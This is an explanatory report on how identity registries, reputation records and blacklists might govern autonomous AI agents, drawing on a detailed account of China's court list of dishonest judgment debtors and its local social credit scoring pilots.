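# Reputation and Blacklisting Systems for Governing Autonomous AI Agents

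## What registries and blacklists for AI agents are meant to do

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as buying, messaging or running code, with little step-by-step human direction. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and would be accountable for its actions. As agents begin to deal with strangers' agents, engineers and governments have proposed registering agents, storing reports of their behaviour, and circulating lists of agents to refuse. Trade registers, credit bureaus and seller ratings already serve similar purposes for firms and people.

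The need for registries and blacklists arises from how agents operate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, describes this as a loop. A language model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out with whatever tools it has, the result goes back to the model, and the cycle repeats. An agent built this way can try another route when the first one fails, so its operator may not know in advance which services or other agents it will deal with.

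How much registries and blacklists matter depends on where the agent works. Inside one company, the company governs every agent and can switch any of them off. On a shared marketplace, the platform's rules bind everyone who joins. On the open internet, no one vouches for any of the parties. Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that most businesses still kept their agents internal or under tight restrictions, and that few deliberately connected them to other agents. Consumers have moved faster. OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in January 2026, could check its user in for a flight or work through a customer-service system on the open web without an existing register of acceptable counterparties.

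### Buying from an unknown agent

Suppose a small furniture importer tells its purchasing agent to get a safety manual translated into Polish for under $60. The agent searches a public directory and finds a translation agent that offers to do it for $35. Nobody at the importer has heard of the seller or reads Polish, so the offer is hard to judge, but paying for the work is easy. The x402 protocol, launched in May 2025 according to *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026), lets software pay for a service over the web in stablecoins, digital tokens that track the value of an ordinary currency.

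In this example, the purchasing agent pays before anyone can judge the work. The seller may return a good translation, nonsense, or nothing at all, and $35 is too little to sue over even if the importer could find out whom to sue. So the agent has to decide both whether to deal with this seller and how much to risk. A seller with an excellent average score might be worth risking $35 on but not $35,000. A careless design treats the two decisions as one. *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for authorising payments in agent markets, warns against a buying agent that turns a reputation score straight into a payment, since the score doesn't limit the possible loss.

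### Four kinds of record

Four different tools could help the importer's agent, and discussions of "agent trust" often run them together.

An identity registry gives each agent a lasting identifier that others can look up. The buyer can use it to check that this translator is the same one other customers dealt with last month and, in some designs, to find out who operates it. The identifier doesn't show whether the translator does good work. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, compares the web's new identity layer to learning who is knocking without learning whether to open the door. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, similarly argues that the name of the software behind a request is little help in deciding whether to grant it. An entry may not even correspond to a working agent. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined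 registries under ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard for agent identity, reputation and validation, and found that most registered identities were placeholders.

A reputation record stores reports of an agent's past conduct so that others can judge whether to deal with it. Gatta and colleagues distinguish how favourable the reports are from how long the track record is, a difference that a single score hides. A perfect average from three jobs is much weaker evidence than the same average from three thousand. A buyer also cannot tell from the score alone whether the jobs took place. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* put the cost of fabricating a reputation on the ERC-8004 registries at between about 0.25 and 5.5 cents, depending on the blockchain.

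An exclusion list, or blacklist, is a shared list of agents or operators that participants refuse or restrict. It provides a judgment of an agent's conduct instead of the history behind it. If the translator is on the list, the buyer learns that someone with the power to list it judged its conduct bad enough to do so. That judgment is only as reliable as the evidence and procedure behind it. The buyer learns much less if the translator is absent, because it may be honest, may not have been caught yet, or may have registered that morning.

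A list of approved parties reverses the default, so participants refuse everyone who is not on it. The buyer learns that a list-keeper has admitted the seller, presumably after some check. As a related precaution, Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations whose agents meet strangers adopt an explicit policy on which counterparties the agents may engage, at what stakes and after how much verification. Approved lists work better than blacklists against cheats who change their names, because a new name starts with no permissions. However, honest newcomers get no work until someone admits them, and whoever controls admission gains considerable power over the market. Buyers also cannot tell from a seller's absence whether it is dishonest or has not yet been examined.

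The last three tools all depend on the identity registry. A bad report or a ban has to be attached to a lasting identity, or it can disappear when the identity does.

### How agents differ from people as targets

Record-keeping for people and firms works on the assumption that each record refers to a single party that keeps the same identity and is affected by the consequences. All three parts of this assumption hold less reliably for AI agents.

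Agents can be copied, so an operator can run many instances of the same one at once, each with its own context and tasks. If the translator's fault lies in its model or standing instructions, every instance shares it, and banning one leaves the others running. If the fault came from a bad document that only one instance read, banning them all removes many that work properly. Flanagan reports that working groups at the 127th meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, discussed this difference between a piece of software and one running instance of it. Agents that create subagents for part of a task complicate the distinction further. The usual remedy for duplicate human accounts is a proof-of-personhood scheme, which uses biometrics or social ties to establish that an account belongs to one unique human. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026)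 points out that such schemes don't work for agents, because an agent has no body and copying it costs almost nothing.

Their identifiers can also be cheap to replace. Identity reset, which economists call whitewashing, means dropping an identifier with a bad record and returning under a new one. The translation agent's operator could take a week of payments, deliver useless work and reopen under another name. In Gatta and colleagues' model, the seller weighs the future business a good name would bring against the money it can take now, minus the cost of starting again. A good name gives the seller more to lose, but it also attracts the larger jobs that make cheating worthwhile. They add that a reset costs more than the price of a new identifier. Even if registration is free, a newcomer has to win customers, which can be expensive where buyers are slow to trust new names.

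Sybil identities are multiple identifiers that one party secretly controls, often to fake feedback. They let that party fabricate a good record rather than just reset a bad one. Reid and colleagues give the example of a malicious agent that registers as A, B, C and D, then has A, B and C report happy dealings with D. To a buyer, D looks like a popular seller with several independent customers. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) notes that a malicious participant can use multiple identities to evade punishment and to amplify its influence.

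On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, or nearly ninety agents per person. Reid and colleagues count this as evidence of identity fabrication, which may be too strong, because one person can run ninety agents openly. Still, the ratio means that the number of accounts is a poor guide to the number of independent opinions.

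Finally, someone other than the agent answers for its conduct. Dismissal and liability restrain a human employee but do not apply to an agent, so Reid and colleagues want an identifiable party to answer for each one. A ban on the translator works mostly by costing its operator money. Operators therefore have reason to break the link between themselves and their agents, and *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) models, among other threats, a human owner who does not accept responsibility for what an autonomous agent did. Binding every agent to a named operator would also solve much of the problem with copies and resets, but it would reduce privacy. Flanagan worries that services could link the activities of a person's various agents and infer a medical condition, or a job search that the person's employer doesn't know about.

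### Agent identity as public policy

Official bodies took up the subject in 2026, focusing mostly on agent identity. In February, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It outlined a project to apply existing identity standards to agents and link each agent's actions to a user. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports more than 600 formal responses. The project's first phase covers agents inside enterprises but not external agents from untrusted sources, so it does not address the importer's problem.

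NIST's follow-up post, *Back to the Future*, argued that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates them. It acknowledged that this is harder for consumer agents, because the business an agent contacts has little or no control over the agent's identity and may not be able to tell it from a human. The series continued on 27 October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026).

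The US intelligence agencies have a similar gap because they lack a common identity system. On 10 August 2026 their chief information officer, Douglas Cossa, told a defence conference in Tampa that agents could operate safely on government networks only "if we start with a common identity system". Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity 'on its head'* (2026) described the requirement as a digital birth certificate for agents, people and devices, and as the basis for deciding what each agent may do. Cossa's office planned to start pilots that autumn. The metaphor is fairly exact, because a birth certificate identifies someone but does not record their later behaviour. Cossa's proposal therefore amounts to an identity registry with permissions attached, and a reputation record or a blacklist would be a further step.

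Reid and colleagues argue that the open internet lags behind because agent credentials have no widely trusted issuer, without which they are meaningless. They consider the technical standards mature, but say no single body has both the standing and the funding to become that issuer.

### The Chinese precedent

The largest modern experiment with these tools is China's social credit system, an umbrella policy for recording and publicising whether people and companies obey laws and court orders. Its best-known part is a public list, which the courts have kept since 2013, of debtors who are said to be refusing to obey judgments they could obey. Regulators keep blacklists for their own sectors, such as food safety, and dozens of cities have run local pilots, some of which awarded points for good behaviour. There is no national score. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, which the German research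 institute MERICS updated in May 2022, found that an all-encompassing score had never been planned, and that points schemes that went beyond legal duties had ended or become voluntary.

China's system began from a problem similar to identity reset. According to MERICS, serious offenders used to move elsewhere and repeat their misdeeds without much consequence. The government responded by giving every person and organisation a standard, lasting number and requiring agencies to share what they knew. The numbering largely succeeded, but the sharing went worse. For various sector blacklists, MERICS found that only 10 to 25 per cent of the records effectively reached the central databases. Agent registries have barely reached the stage where the identity problem is mostly solved, so China offers evidence on what happens to a blacklist after that point, including which conduct gets listed, how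 far the penalties spread and how mistakes persist.

The comparison with Chinese debtors has one large weakness. A person has legal rights and cannot shed an identity number, whereas an operator can delete an agent and launch its replacement the same afternoon. Chinese evidence that listing changes behaviour may therefore overstate what a ban would do to agents whose operators stay hidden. The moral objections also differ, since permanently barring a piece of software from a marketplace without a hearing may wrong nobody. But if the ban reaches the operator, it falls on a person or firm with a living to make, and the objections to blacklisting debtors apply again.

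### What a registry designer has to decide

Anyone designing or critiquing an agent registry has to settle the following questions in roughly this order, because a mistake on an early one undermines the later answers.

1. What an entry attaches to: a piece of software, a running instance, a payment address, the operator, or several of these together.
2. What the registry accepts as evidence of conduct, and from whom.
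3. Whether losing a good record would cost the operator enough to change how the agent behaves. Where it would not, the designer may need a stake, meaning money that the operator deposits in advance and forfeits on proven misconduct.
4. Which conduct justifies a listing, and how many wrongful listings are tolerable for the sake of catching real offenders.
5. What participants refuse to a listed party, which could be one kind of transaction or every dealing with anything the same operator runs.
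6. How a listed party finds out, contests the entry and gets it removed.
7. Who keeps the list, and under what law.

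## How the Chinese court list of debtors works

China's courts began publishing a list of debtors because many people who won civil cases could not collect the money. According to the courts' figures for 2008 to 2012, which Agarwal, Gu and colleagues (2024) repeat in *Regional Power*, more than 70 per cent of judgment debtors escaped, evaded or violently resisted enforcement, and only 30 per cent complied voluntarily. These two groups cover all debtors, so the 70 per cent must include those who simply had no money. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the problem to weak property registers, light penalties and poor coordination between agencies, among other things.

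The backlog of unsatisfied judgments kept growing after the list opened in October 2013. Liu Guixiang, a senior judge at the Supreme People's Court, China's highest, said in January 2016 that such cases had risen from 3.4 million in 2013 to 4.8 million in 2015, according to Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People's Court & 43 other central institutions commit to punishing judgment debtors*. This rise of about 40 per cent doesn't prove that the list failed, because many agencies were not yet acting on it.

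Agarwal and colleagues trace the list's legal basis to a 2007 amendment to the Civil Procedure Law, which let courts stop debtors leaving the country, record their non-compliance in credit systems and name them in the media. The Supreme People's Court then set up a national list in the seven articles of its *最高人民法院关于公布失信被执行人名单信息的若干规定* (2013), roughly "provisions on publishing the list of dishonest judgment debtors". The court expanded the provisions to thirteen articles in a 2017 version with the same title, in effect since 1 May 2017.

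### From the judgment to the listing

A hypothetical decorator, Chen, loses a lawsuit to a tile supplier and owes it 300,000 yuan (about $43,000). She does not pay, so the supplier asks the court to enforce the judgment. The court sends her an enforcement notice, which sets a deadline and must warn her that she could be put on the list.

Missing the deadline is not enough to put her there. Under the 2017 provisions, the court must list a debtor who has not met the obligation and who does at least one of the following:

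1. refuses to pay despite being able to;
2. obstructs or resists enforcement, for example with forged evidence, violence or threats;
3. evades enforcement through sham lawsuits or arbitration, or by hiding or transferring property;
4. breaks the rules on reporting property to the court;
5. breaks an order restricting spending;
6. refuses without good reason to carry out a settlement made with the creditor during enforcement.

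In 2013, every ground for listing a debtor required that the debtor be able to pay. The 2017 amendment kept that condition for the first ground only. If Chen cannot pay and also fails to report her property, the fourth ground covers her, and on the wording of the provisions the court has to list her. Descriptions of the list, including the one in Agarwal and colleagues, often say that everyone on it can pay and won't, but that has not been the rule since the amendment.

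The court also cannot list Chen on the first ground if she has given enough security, if it has already frozen enough of her property to cover the debt, or if another debtor has to pay before she does. It cannot list minors on any ground.

The supplier can ask the court to list Chen, and the court then has fifteen days to decide. The court can also list her without a request. Either way, it must issue a written decision with reasons, signed by the court's president, and serve it on her. The 2013 version of the provisions required a written decision but no reasons or president's signature, and it set no deadline. The decision takes effect on the day the court makes it, which may be before Chen has read it. The provisions don't require a hearing first, so her chance to object comes after she is listed.

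### What the court publishes, and for how long

Chen's public record gives her name, sex, age and identity card number, what she owes, how much of it she has paid, what she did to get listed, and the court and case number. For a company, the court publishes its name, its standard identification number and the name of its legal representative, the person registered to act for the firm. Every court must enter its listings in a single national database that anyone can search, according to China Justice Observer's *7 Tips on the List of Dishonest Judgment Debtors in Chinese Courts* (2018). Courts may also publish them in newspapers, on television or on their own noticeboards. In practice, courts hide part of the identity number from the public, according to Cao's *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings* (2026). The court also sends the record to banks, credit agencies and government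 departments, which can impose their own penalties.

How long Chen stays on the list depends on why the court put her there. If she refused to pay although she could, the entry has no end date. For the other five grounds, the term is two years. The court can add one to three years if she used serious violence or threats, or if she committed several of the acts that count as grounds for listing. The 2013 provisions had no fixed terms.

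The court must delete an open-ended listing within three working days if, for example, Chen pays the debt, the court collects it, she settles with the supplier and carries out the settlement, or the court approves the supplier's written request to remove her. If she is removed at the supplier's request, the supplier cannot have her listed again for six months.

A debtor with no assets left can also get off the list. Once the court has closed the current round of enforcement, it must delete the entry if at least two searches of its online asset system have found nothing and nobody has offered a useful lead. The remaining grounds for removal are legal events, such as a retrial or a bankruptcy that suspends enforcement. In 2013 a debtor could get off the list only through full payment, a completed settlement or a ruling that ended enforcement, so someone who had run out of money could stay listed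 for years.

Fixed-term listings are stricter in that none of these events obliges the court to remove a debtor before the term ends. If Chen hid her van from the court and later paid her whole debt, the court could still decide whether to remove her early. The rule punishes the evasion separately from the debt, but it also gives a debtor who has already been caught less reason to pay.

### Spending restrictions are a separate order

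The bans on flights and fast trains come from a separate set of rules, which the Supreme People's Court issued in 2010, three years before the list existed, and amended in July 2015. *Einige Bestimmungen zur Beschränkung von hohen Ausgaben von Vollstreckungsschuldnern* (2015) is a German translation of the amended text. Under the amended rules, a court may restrict the spending of any debtor who misses the deadline in the enforcement notice, after considering the debtor's conduct and ability to pay. It must do so if the debtor is on the list. So Chen could lose the right to fly before she appears on the list, or even if she never does.

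The order bars her from planes, soft sleeper berths, every seat on trains whose numbers begin with G (the fastest ones) and first class on other fast trains. She can still take a second-class seat on a slower train. She may not spend heavily at starred hotels, nightclubs or golf courses, buy property, take holidays, buy a car that her business doesn't need or send her children to expensive private schools. If she needs one of these things to live or to run her business, she has to ask the court for permission.

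When the debtor is a company, the order also binds its legal representative, its main manager, anyone directly responsible for the failure to pay and whoever actually controls the firm. These people can apply to use their own money for private spending. Extending the order to them is the nearest Chinese counterpart to a ban that extends from an AI agent to its operator, and it depends on the court knowing who they are.

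A debtor who breaks the order can be fined, detained or, in serious cases, prosecuted. A business that sells to the debtor after receiving the court's notice may also be liable. Courts have to run a telephone line or mailbox for tips from the public. Breaking the order is also the fifth ground for listing, so an unlisted debtor who buys a plane ticket can end up on the list.

The two measures end differently. The court may lift the restrictions if Chen provides real security or the supplier agrees, and it must lift them once she has paid in full. The 2015 rules do not mention debtors whose assets the court has failed to find, so a penniless debtor could leave the public list and still be barred from flying.

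### Court enforcement or social credit

Jeremy Daum of China Law Translate, a website on Chinese law, thinks it is probably best to see the list "solely as a court enforcement mechanism" and not as social credit. *Reflections on the Fundamental Role of Trust AND/AS Worthiness in Social Ordering* (2025) quotes his argument at length. Entry to the list requires an effective legal judgment against the debtor. The penalties derive loosely from the courts' power to preserve assets, and the travel and school restrictions that Western media associate with social credit come almost entirely from this list. Courts could already restrict debtors' spending in 2010, which also supports his view.

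The list is officially part of the social credit system. The 2013 and 2017 provisions both include building that system among their purposes. The Yinchuan government's *严重失信主体名单汇总*, a summary taken from the 2024 national catalogue of credit penalties, puts the court list first among the lists of serious offenders, ahead of those for suppliers banned from government procurement and people who refuse military service. In January 2016, 43 other state and Communist Party bodies signed an agreement to penalise the people and firms on the court list.

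Daum's reading fits how a debtor gets onto and off the list better than it fits what happens in between, when agencies unconnected to the debt act on the entry. His point about judgments is more useful for designing an agent registry. Chen's listing starts from a debt that a court has already established, and she can usually end it by paying. When a marketplace bans an agent over customer complaints, there is no prior judgment and no sum that would settle the matter. Evidence from the Chinese list is therefore most relevant to bans that enforce an existing decision, such as an arbitration award that an operator refuses to pay.

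### Counting entries and people

Most official statistics on the list count entries (literally "person-times"), not individuals. If Chen ignores three judgments, she can account for three entries, and if the court removes her and lists her again, she accounts for another. English-language reports often count these entries as people. *Information of 9 million defaulters made public since 2013* (Cao, 2017) gave a total of 8.87 million "people" in November 2017. This was almost certainly the same running total that reached 9.961 million by March 2018. *How Does China's System of Dishonest Judgment Debtors Operate?* (China Justice Observer, 2019) gives that later figure in person-times.

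The running total reached 11.23 million in mid-2018, according to Xinhua's *Credit defaulters forced to repay 520b yuan in 1st half of 2018* (2018), and 13.22 million by March 2019, according to China Daily's *Courts keeping tabs on those who remain in debt* (2019).

The number of refused tickets grew faster than the number of entries on the list. By March 2018 the courts had counted 10.148 million refusals for flights and 3.912 million for fast trains. A year later China Daily reported 19.41 million for flights and 5.61 million for rail journeys, which it described as the total for three years. If the figures are comparable, refusals for flights nearly doubled while entries rose by a third. The number of refusals depends on how often debtors try to travel and how thoroughly ticket sellers check, so it is a poor measure of how many people the courts have barred from flying.

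The number on the list at any one time is smaller than the running total, because names come off the list. *地区失信环境与企业现金持有* (邱, 王 and 张, 2024) cites the courts' enforcement website for a figure of just over 8.01 million people and firms on 15 February 2023. Most were probably individuals, since *城门失火，殃及池鱼* (叶, 杨 and colleagues, 2020) put the number of defaulting firms at a little over 600,000 in 2018.

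In 2024 the list shrank for the first time in a decade. Courts made 2.457 million new entries that year, 23.4 per cent fewer than in 2023, which implies about 3.2 million in 2023. There were 2.821 million exits through credit repair, the procedures for ending a record or its effects. These figures come from a text the top court released in July 2025, which *Reflections on the Fundamental Role of Trust AND/AS Worthiness in Social Ordering* reprints with a working translation. The translation again misrenders the 2.457 million entries as people.

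The number of debtors on the list fell by a further 5.2 per cent in 2025, according to the Supreme People's Court's annual report to the legislature, *最高人民法院工作报告* (2026). Cao reported that in January 2026 Shao Changmao, a deputy head of the court's enforcement department, called the second fall a "positive signal" and took it as a sign that the courts' measures were working.

The work report suggests a less flattering explanation, which is that courts may be listing a smaller share of debtors. That would shorten the list even if debtors had not become more honest. The report mentions the fall in the same sentence as two policies: courts do not list debtors who really have no assets, and they give grace periods to debtors who are willing and potentially able to pay. The list did not shrink for lack of cases, since courts closed 10.54 million enforcement cases in 2025, 15.55 per cent more than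 in 2024.

Judging by convictions, the courts rarely go further. *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report* (Zhu, 2026) states that they convicted 4,461 people in 2025 of refusing to carry out a judgment or ruling. That is about one conviction for every 2,400 enforcement cases closed.

### Whether the list makes debtors pay

The top court's main evidence for the list is a count of debtors who paid or settled. In its July 2025 text, the court said that pressure from the list and the spending restrictions had led to 17.1 million such cases between October 2013 and 30 June 2025, again counted in person-times. An earlier version of the count was 2.215 million in March 2018.

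Some debtors do pay for this reason. China Daily's *Court blacklist derails debt defaulters* (2016) describes a businesswoman named Liang, who had almost forgotten a five-year-old dispute until the restrictions stopped her from travelling home. One of her employees deposited 400,000 yuan with the court the same day, and the court later took her off the list. Liang had the money and badly wanted to travel. Her case is good evidence that the travel ban can make debtors pay, but it shows little about the effect of publicity, since the ban could have worked just as well if her name had never been public.

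The 17.1 million is much harder to interpret, because nobody knows how many of those debtors would have paid anyway. According to the courts, 30 per cent complied voluntarily before the list existed. The total also includes both payments and settlements, and it combines the effects of the list and the restrictions, which also apply to unlisted debtors. Dividing it by the number of listings would therefore not give a success rate.

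Comparing the years before and after the list's launch doesn't isolate its effect. China Daily reported that courts closed 9.44 million enforcement cases from 2013 to 2015, more than 28 per cent above the figure for 2010 to 2012. But courts were also getting better at finding debtors' money. By 2019 the top court was exchanging data on defaulters with more than 3,900 banks and other financial institutions to trace their savings, shares, cars and property. A debtor may pay simply because the court can find and freeze their account.

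Testing the claim requires a comparison group of debtors who resemble the listed ones but whom the courts did not list. The system's uneven start might have provided one. According to Supreme People's Court Monitor, a judge in Hubei province wrote in April 2016 that the system was operating only in some economically advanced areas, and that banks and transport companies were applying it but education and travel authorities were not. A researcher could compare repayment in places that connected early with repayment in similar places that connected late.

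Econometric studies of the list have mostly measured its effect on people who are not on it. Agarwal and colleagues followed the credit card spending of 432,088 people from June 2013 to December 2015 and matched it to the number of debtors listed by their local court. To get closer to a causal estimate, they used a difference-in-differences design, comparing how spending changed after the list's launch in places with more and fewer listed debtors. A rise of one percentage point in local listed debtors went with a 10.39 per cent fall in spending by other residents, and the effect disappeared after about three months. People also applied for fewer credit cards, though banks were no less willing to approve them.

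If the percentage point in the headline result refers to a share of residents, as the description suggests, it is a very large change, because the 8.01 million people and firms on the list in 2023 equalled about 0.6 per cent of China's population. The result also concerns neighbours' shopping and does not show whether the listed debtors paid.

赖 and 刘 (2025), in *失信惩戒、威慑溢出与共同股东联结企业纳税遵从*, examine deterrence more directly. They studied companies listed on China's stock exchanges from 2014 to 2022 and found that when a court blacklisted a firm, other firms that shared shareholders with it complied better with their tax obligations, though they were not blacklisted themselves. The effect was stronger where courts were more efficient and outside attention was greater. Blacklisting can therefore change the behaviour of connected firms, at least on tax, but this finding does not show whether it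 makes the blacklisted firm pay its creditor.

Two other studies use the list to gauge how untrustworthy a region's businesses are. 叶 and colleagues found that sound firms had more trouble raising money in regions with more listed firms, and 邱 and colleagues found that firms in such regions held more cash. Neither study tests how being listed affects the debtor.

Private lenders provide better direct evidence on public naming. *Shaming Microloan Delinquents* reports a field experiment in which a Chinese microlender warned on its loan application forms that it would consider writing borrowers' names on a blackboard outside its village office if they were more than 40 days late. The warning reduced the share of borrowers who fell behind by 18.6 per cent from a baseline of 79.5 per cent, and the average borrower's delinquency rate by 5.6 per cent from a baseline of 15.2 per cent. It worked partly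 because borrowers feared losing the informal help that villagers give one another in hard times. A national database of strangers creates much less of that pressure. The lender also warned people before they borrowed, which may have deterred some who were unlikely to repay, whereas Chen is warned after she has lost in court.

*Angry Borrowers* found that when debt collectors shamed late borrowers by targeting their social circles, the default rate rose substantially. Collectors had too much work to pursue every loan, so the study could compare borrowers they shamed with similar ones they never got to. Shaming apparently made borrowers angry enough to retaliate. The reaction was stronger among those who could more easily borrow elsewhere, so a registry may also backfire if its targets can move to another market or return under a new name.

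## How the local scoring pilots worked

Unlike the court list, which a debtor is either on or off, the local pilots scored residents with points. A minority of local governments ran them, under rules they wrote themselves. Stanford SCCEI's *Assessing China’s “National Model” Social Credit System*, a summary of research by Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas, counts 19 such schemes among about 330 Chinese cities. Some scored every adult and penalized people with low grades. Others were phone apps that residents could join to get discounts.

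### Suining county

In 2007 Suining had the third-largest population of the 52 county-level areas in Jiangsu, a rich eastern province, and the lowest output per person. *Trust is good, control is better* (Knight, 2025) reports that the county's leaders partly blamed local customs for the low output. In a 2009 book, the county's Party committee called residents "fond of arguing, combative and highly litigious". Before settling its rules, the county gathered 5,000 questionnaire responses from the public and revised the plan 19 times. It began collecting data in January 2010.

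Every resident started with 1,000 points, and the rules listed 29 acts that would change the score. The deduction was 35 points for counterfeiting, breaching the one-child policy or clashing with urban management officers, 50 for theft, traffic offences or breaches of family morality, and 100 for spreading misinformation or libel. The county planned to total the scores every quarter and convert them into grades, with an A for more than 970 points and a D for fewer than 600. Knight writes that scores could rise as well as fall. *The Social Credit System and China's Rule of Law* (von Blomberg, 2018) gives 1,000 as the maximum, in which case good deeds could only win back lost points.

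Suppose a fruit seller called Li runs a red light. She drops from 1,000 points to 950 and loses her A. An argument with urban management officers about her stall takes her to 915, and passing on a false rumour takes her to 815. She would have to lose over 215 more points to reach a D. Any deduction of 35 points was enough to end an A, but a resident with no other offences could commit eight traffic violations and still have 600 points, just enough to avoid a D. The early results fit this pattern, as SHINE's *County publicly rates its residents A-D* reported that only 24 people had a C or D.

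Residents with good grades could expect better loan terms, preferential treatment in public services and scholarships, according to von Blomberg. Those with bad grades faced limits on loans and welfare and had difficulty renewing business licences. Officials needed an A or B for promotion. The county sent residents a text message explaining each change in their score, and they could ask the local administration or a court to correct a mistake, though the rules contained little detail on how to do so.

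In mid-March 2010, before the first quarter had ended, the county published results for January and February online and on the front page of the local newspaper, with people's names, addresses and total scores. The first list had 812 names, according to Global Voices' *China county citizens subject to moral appraisal* (2010). Knight counts 1,064 good acts and 1,926 bad ones in the first two batches, so the lists covered a tiny fraction of the county's 1.3 million people. The bad acts included jaywalking and paying gas bills late.

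### Rongcheng

Rongcheng, a small city at the eastern tip of Shandong province, ran the best-known scheme. The South China Morning Post's *The complex reality of China’s social credit system* describes how it worked in early 2019. Every adult, including migrant workers, started with 1,000 points and could gain or lose points in more than 200 ways. Residents gained points by volunteering, giving blood, reporting counterfeit goods or attracting investment to the city. They lost points for traffic offences, tax evasion, broken contracts and breaches of family planning policy. The city ranked residents from AAA to D.

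A resident with a AAA got free medical check-ups, 30 cubic metres of free water a year, 300 yuan (about $45) off the heating bill and concessions on bank loans. A resident with a D lost access to government subsidies, could not apply for government jobs or bid for government contracts, and faced limits on borrowing. The grades mattered most to people who worked for the state or wanted to. A senior employee at the city's hospital said that permanent jobs at public institutions required at least an A, and contract jobs such as security guard required at least a B.

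In the villages, people recorded the points by hand. Yang Qiuyun, one of ten "information gatherers" in the village of Jiakuang Majia, walked around with a pen and paper and added up everyone's points each month on an old calculator. She gave one villager 2 points for spending eight hours installing a basketball hoop and another 30 for donating a television worth 3,000 yuan. Two villagers got 10 points each for having a son in the army in Tibet. High scorers received rice, cooking oil and cash from the village committee. Villagers could also lose points for littering or neglecting elderly parents, but Yang said nobody had lost any in the year since the programme began.

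Petitioners in the same city fared much worse. Petitioning means appealing to higher authorities after local officials have failed to help, and local governments dislike it. Under a regulation Rongcheng issued in July 2018, people lost 50 points for petitioning near a major government meeting and automatically received a D for petitioning in "sensitive areas" of Beijing. Another rule deducted 10 points for repeatedly complaining "in spite" through the online petition system.

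A man surnamed Gao had sent more than 1,000 online letters about his mother's medical dispute, which had lasted two decades. The city found that he had broken the online rule 95 times in the three weeks after it took effect. It deducted 10 points for each violation, 950 in total, and his grade fell to D. He would have had 50 points left if he had started with the standard 1,000.

### Reward apps in Fuzhou and Xiamen

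Two cities in the south-eastern province of Fujian launched voluntary scores in 2018. Xiamen's was called Bailu (egret) and Fuzhou's was called Moli (jasmine). Digital Asia Hub published an account by a researcher who visited both cities in spring 2019 and interviewed officials and residents. Both scores ran from 0 to 1,000. In Fuzhou, people received 500 points for signing up and could earn the rest through their records with more than 630 public bodies and other organisations. Neither score used online purchases or social media posts.

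Residents with high scores got small conveniences. In Fuzhou, those with at least 686 points got 20 per cent off subway fares, and those above 683 could use an express queue at one district's government office. Xiamen's library waived its deposit for people with good scores. Fuzhou could deduct between 5 and 150 points for breaking the law, but a low score carried no penalty of its own. Offenders still faced the usual legal punishment, and they could lose the discounts. Officials said they had no plans to add penalties, because they lacked the legal backing.

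Fuzhou had 1.7 million registered users, about a quarter of its population, while Xiamen had 210,059, or about 5 per cent. According to the cities, 64 per cent of Fuzhou's users and 53 per cent of Xiamen's had used their score at least once to get a benefit. These figures probably overstate how much people cared about the scores. Several users in Fuzhou said they had a score only because they used the city's app to ride the subway, and they knew little about what the score did. In Xiamen, the researcher met nobody outside the library who had heard of the score.

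### Who knew, and who kept the records

Reporters who visited Rongcheng disagreed about how much residents cared. One report in a hearing record of the U.S. House of Representatives (2018) describes noticeboards displaying the best scorers, passers-by who spoke of them with pride, and drivers who stopped for pedestrians. The South China Morning Post saw similar noticeboards but found that few people on the street had heard of the system. A taxi driver called it government propaganda that had "nothing to do with our lives". Neither report was a survey, and both could be accurate about the people the reporters met. Public employees did know about the scores, and the hospital employee said she drove more carefully because of them.

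Academic fieldwork in one city also suggests that most residents did not know they were being scored. Tsai, Wang and Lin (2021), in *Hobbling Big Brother*, studied a coastal city they call City Z, which the central government had chosen as a model for social credit. They interviewed 23 people there in late 2020, including six officials running the programme and eleven ordinary residents. The city had been scoring its people on 189 indicators since 2018.

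City Z's scores also barely distinguished one resident from another. Everyone started at 550 points out of 1,000, and 99 per cent of about 6.91 million adults had more than 550. An official told Tsai and colleagues that "dividing the people into different levels will definitely cause protests". Tsai and colleagues suspect that the city set up the scheme to satisfy its superiors while limiting its effects. They are inconsistent about the benefits, listing perks for people with more than 686 points but also reporting that the city had not yet given any rewards or penalties. One of those perks, a subway discount, was available to anyone who used the city's app.

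The records had gaps. By November 2020, 667 government units had uploaded data to City Z's sharing platform, but the courts did not have to contribute and the police sometimes refused. When the statistics bureau carried out a census, it found that the police had uploaded nothing it could use. MERICS judged social credit to be the least digitised of China's high-tech monitoring programmes because it relied heavily on human reports and decisions.

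The most detailed study of unequal treatment is Liu and Rona-Tas's study of another model city, which they call Meritown. They analysed its 2019 rulebook and interviewed more than 100 residents and officials. Stanford SCCEI reports that rural residents faced 28 per cent of the penalties and had only 6 per cent of the opportunities for rewards, compared with 12 per cent and 48 per cent for urban residents. Government employees could earn points in more ways than other people but also lost them for lapses such as playing cards at work. They had to earn bonus points every year to remain eligible for promotion.

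### What a single number hides

A score that adds up points for unrelated behaviour is hard to interpret. In Suining, someone with 950 points might have run a red light, stolen something or mistreated a relative. A bank considering a loan would want to know which, but could not tell from the total alone.

The problem gets worse when good deeds can cancel out bad ones. In Meritown, people lost 50 points for abusing a family member and gained 50 for 300 hours of volunteering, so someone who had done both could have the same score as someone who had done neither. Volunteering does not make a violent person safer to live with, although letting people make up for a bad record has some merit. A record that listed the abuse and the volunteering separately would show both.

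A common scale also gives everything a value in points. By Yang's tally, a point was worth four hours of labour or 100 yuan in donated goods, and having a son in Tibet was worth as much as a week's work. The scale made these things equivalent even if no one in the village believed they were. Two parents also earned points for something their sons were doing.

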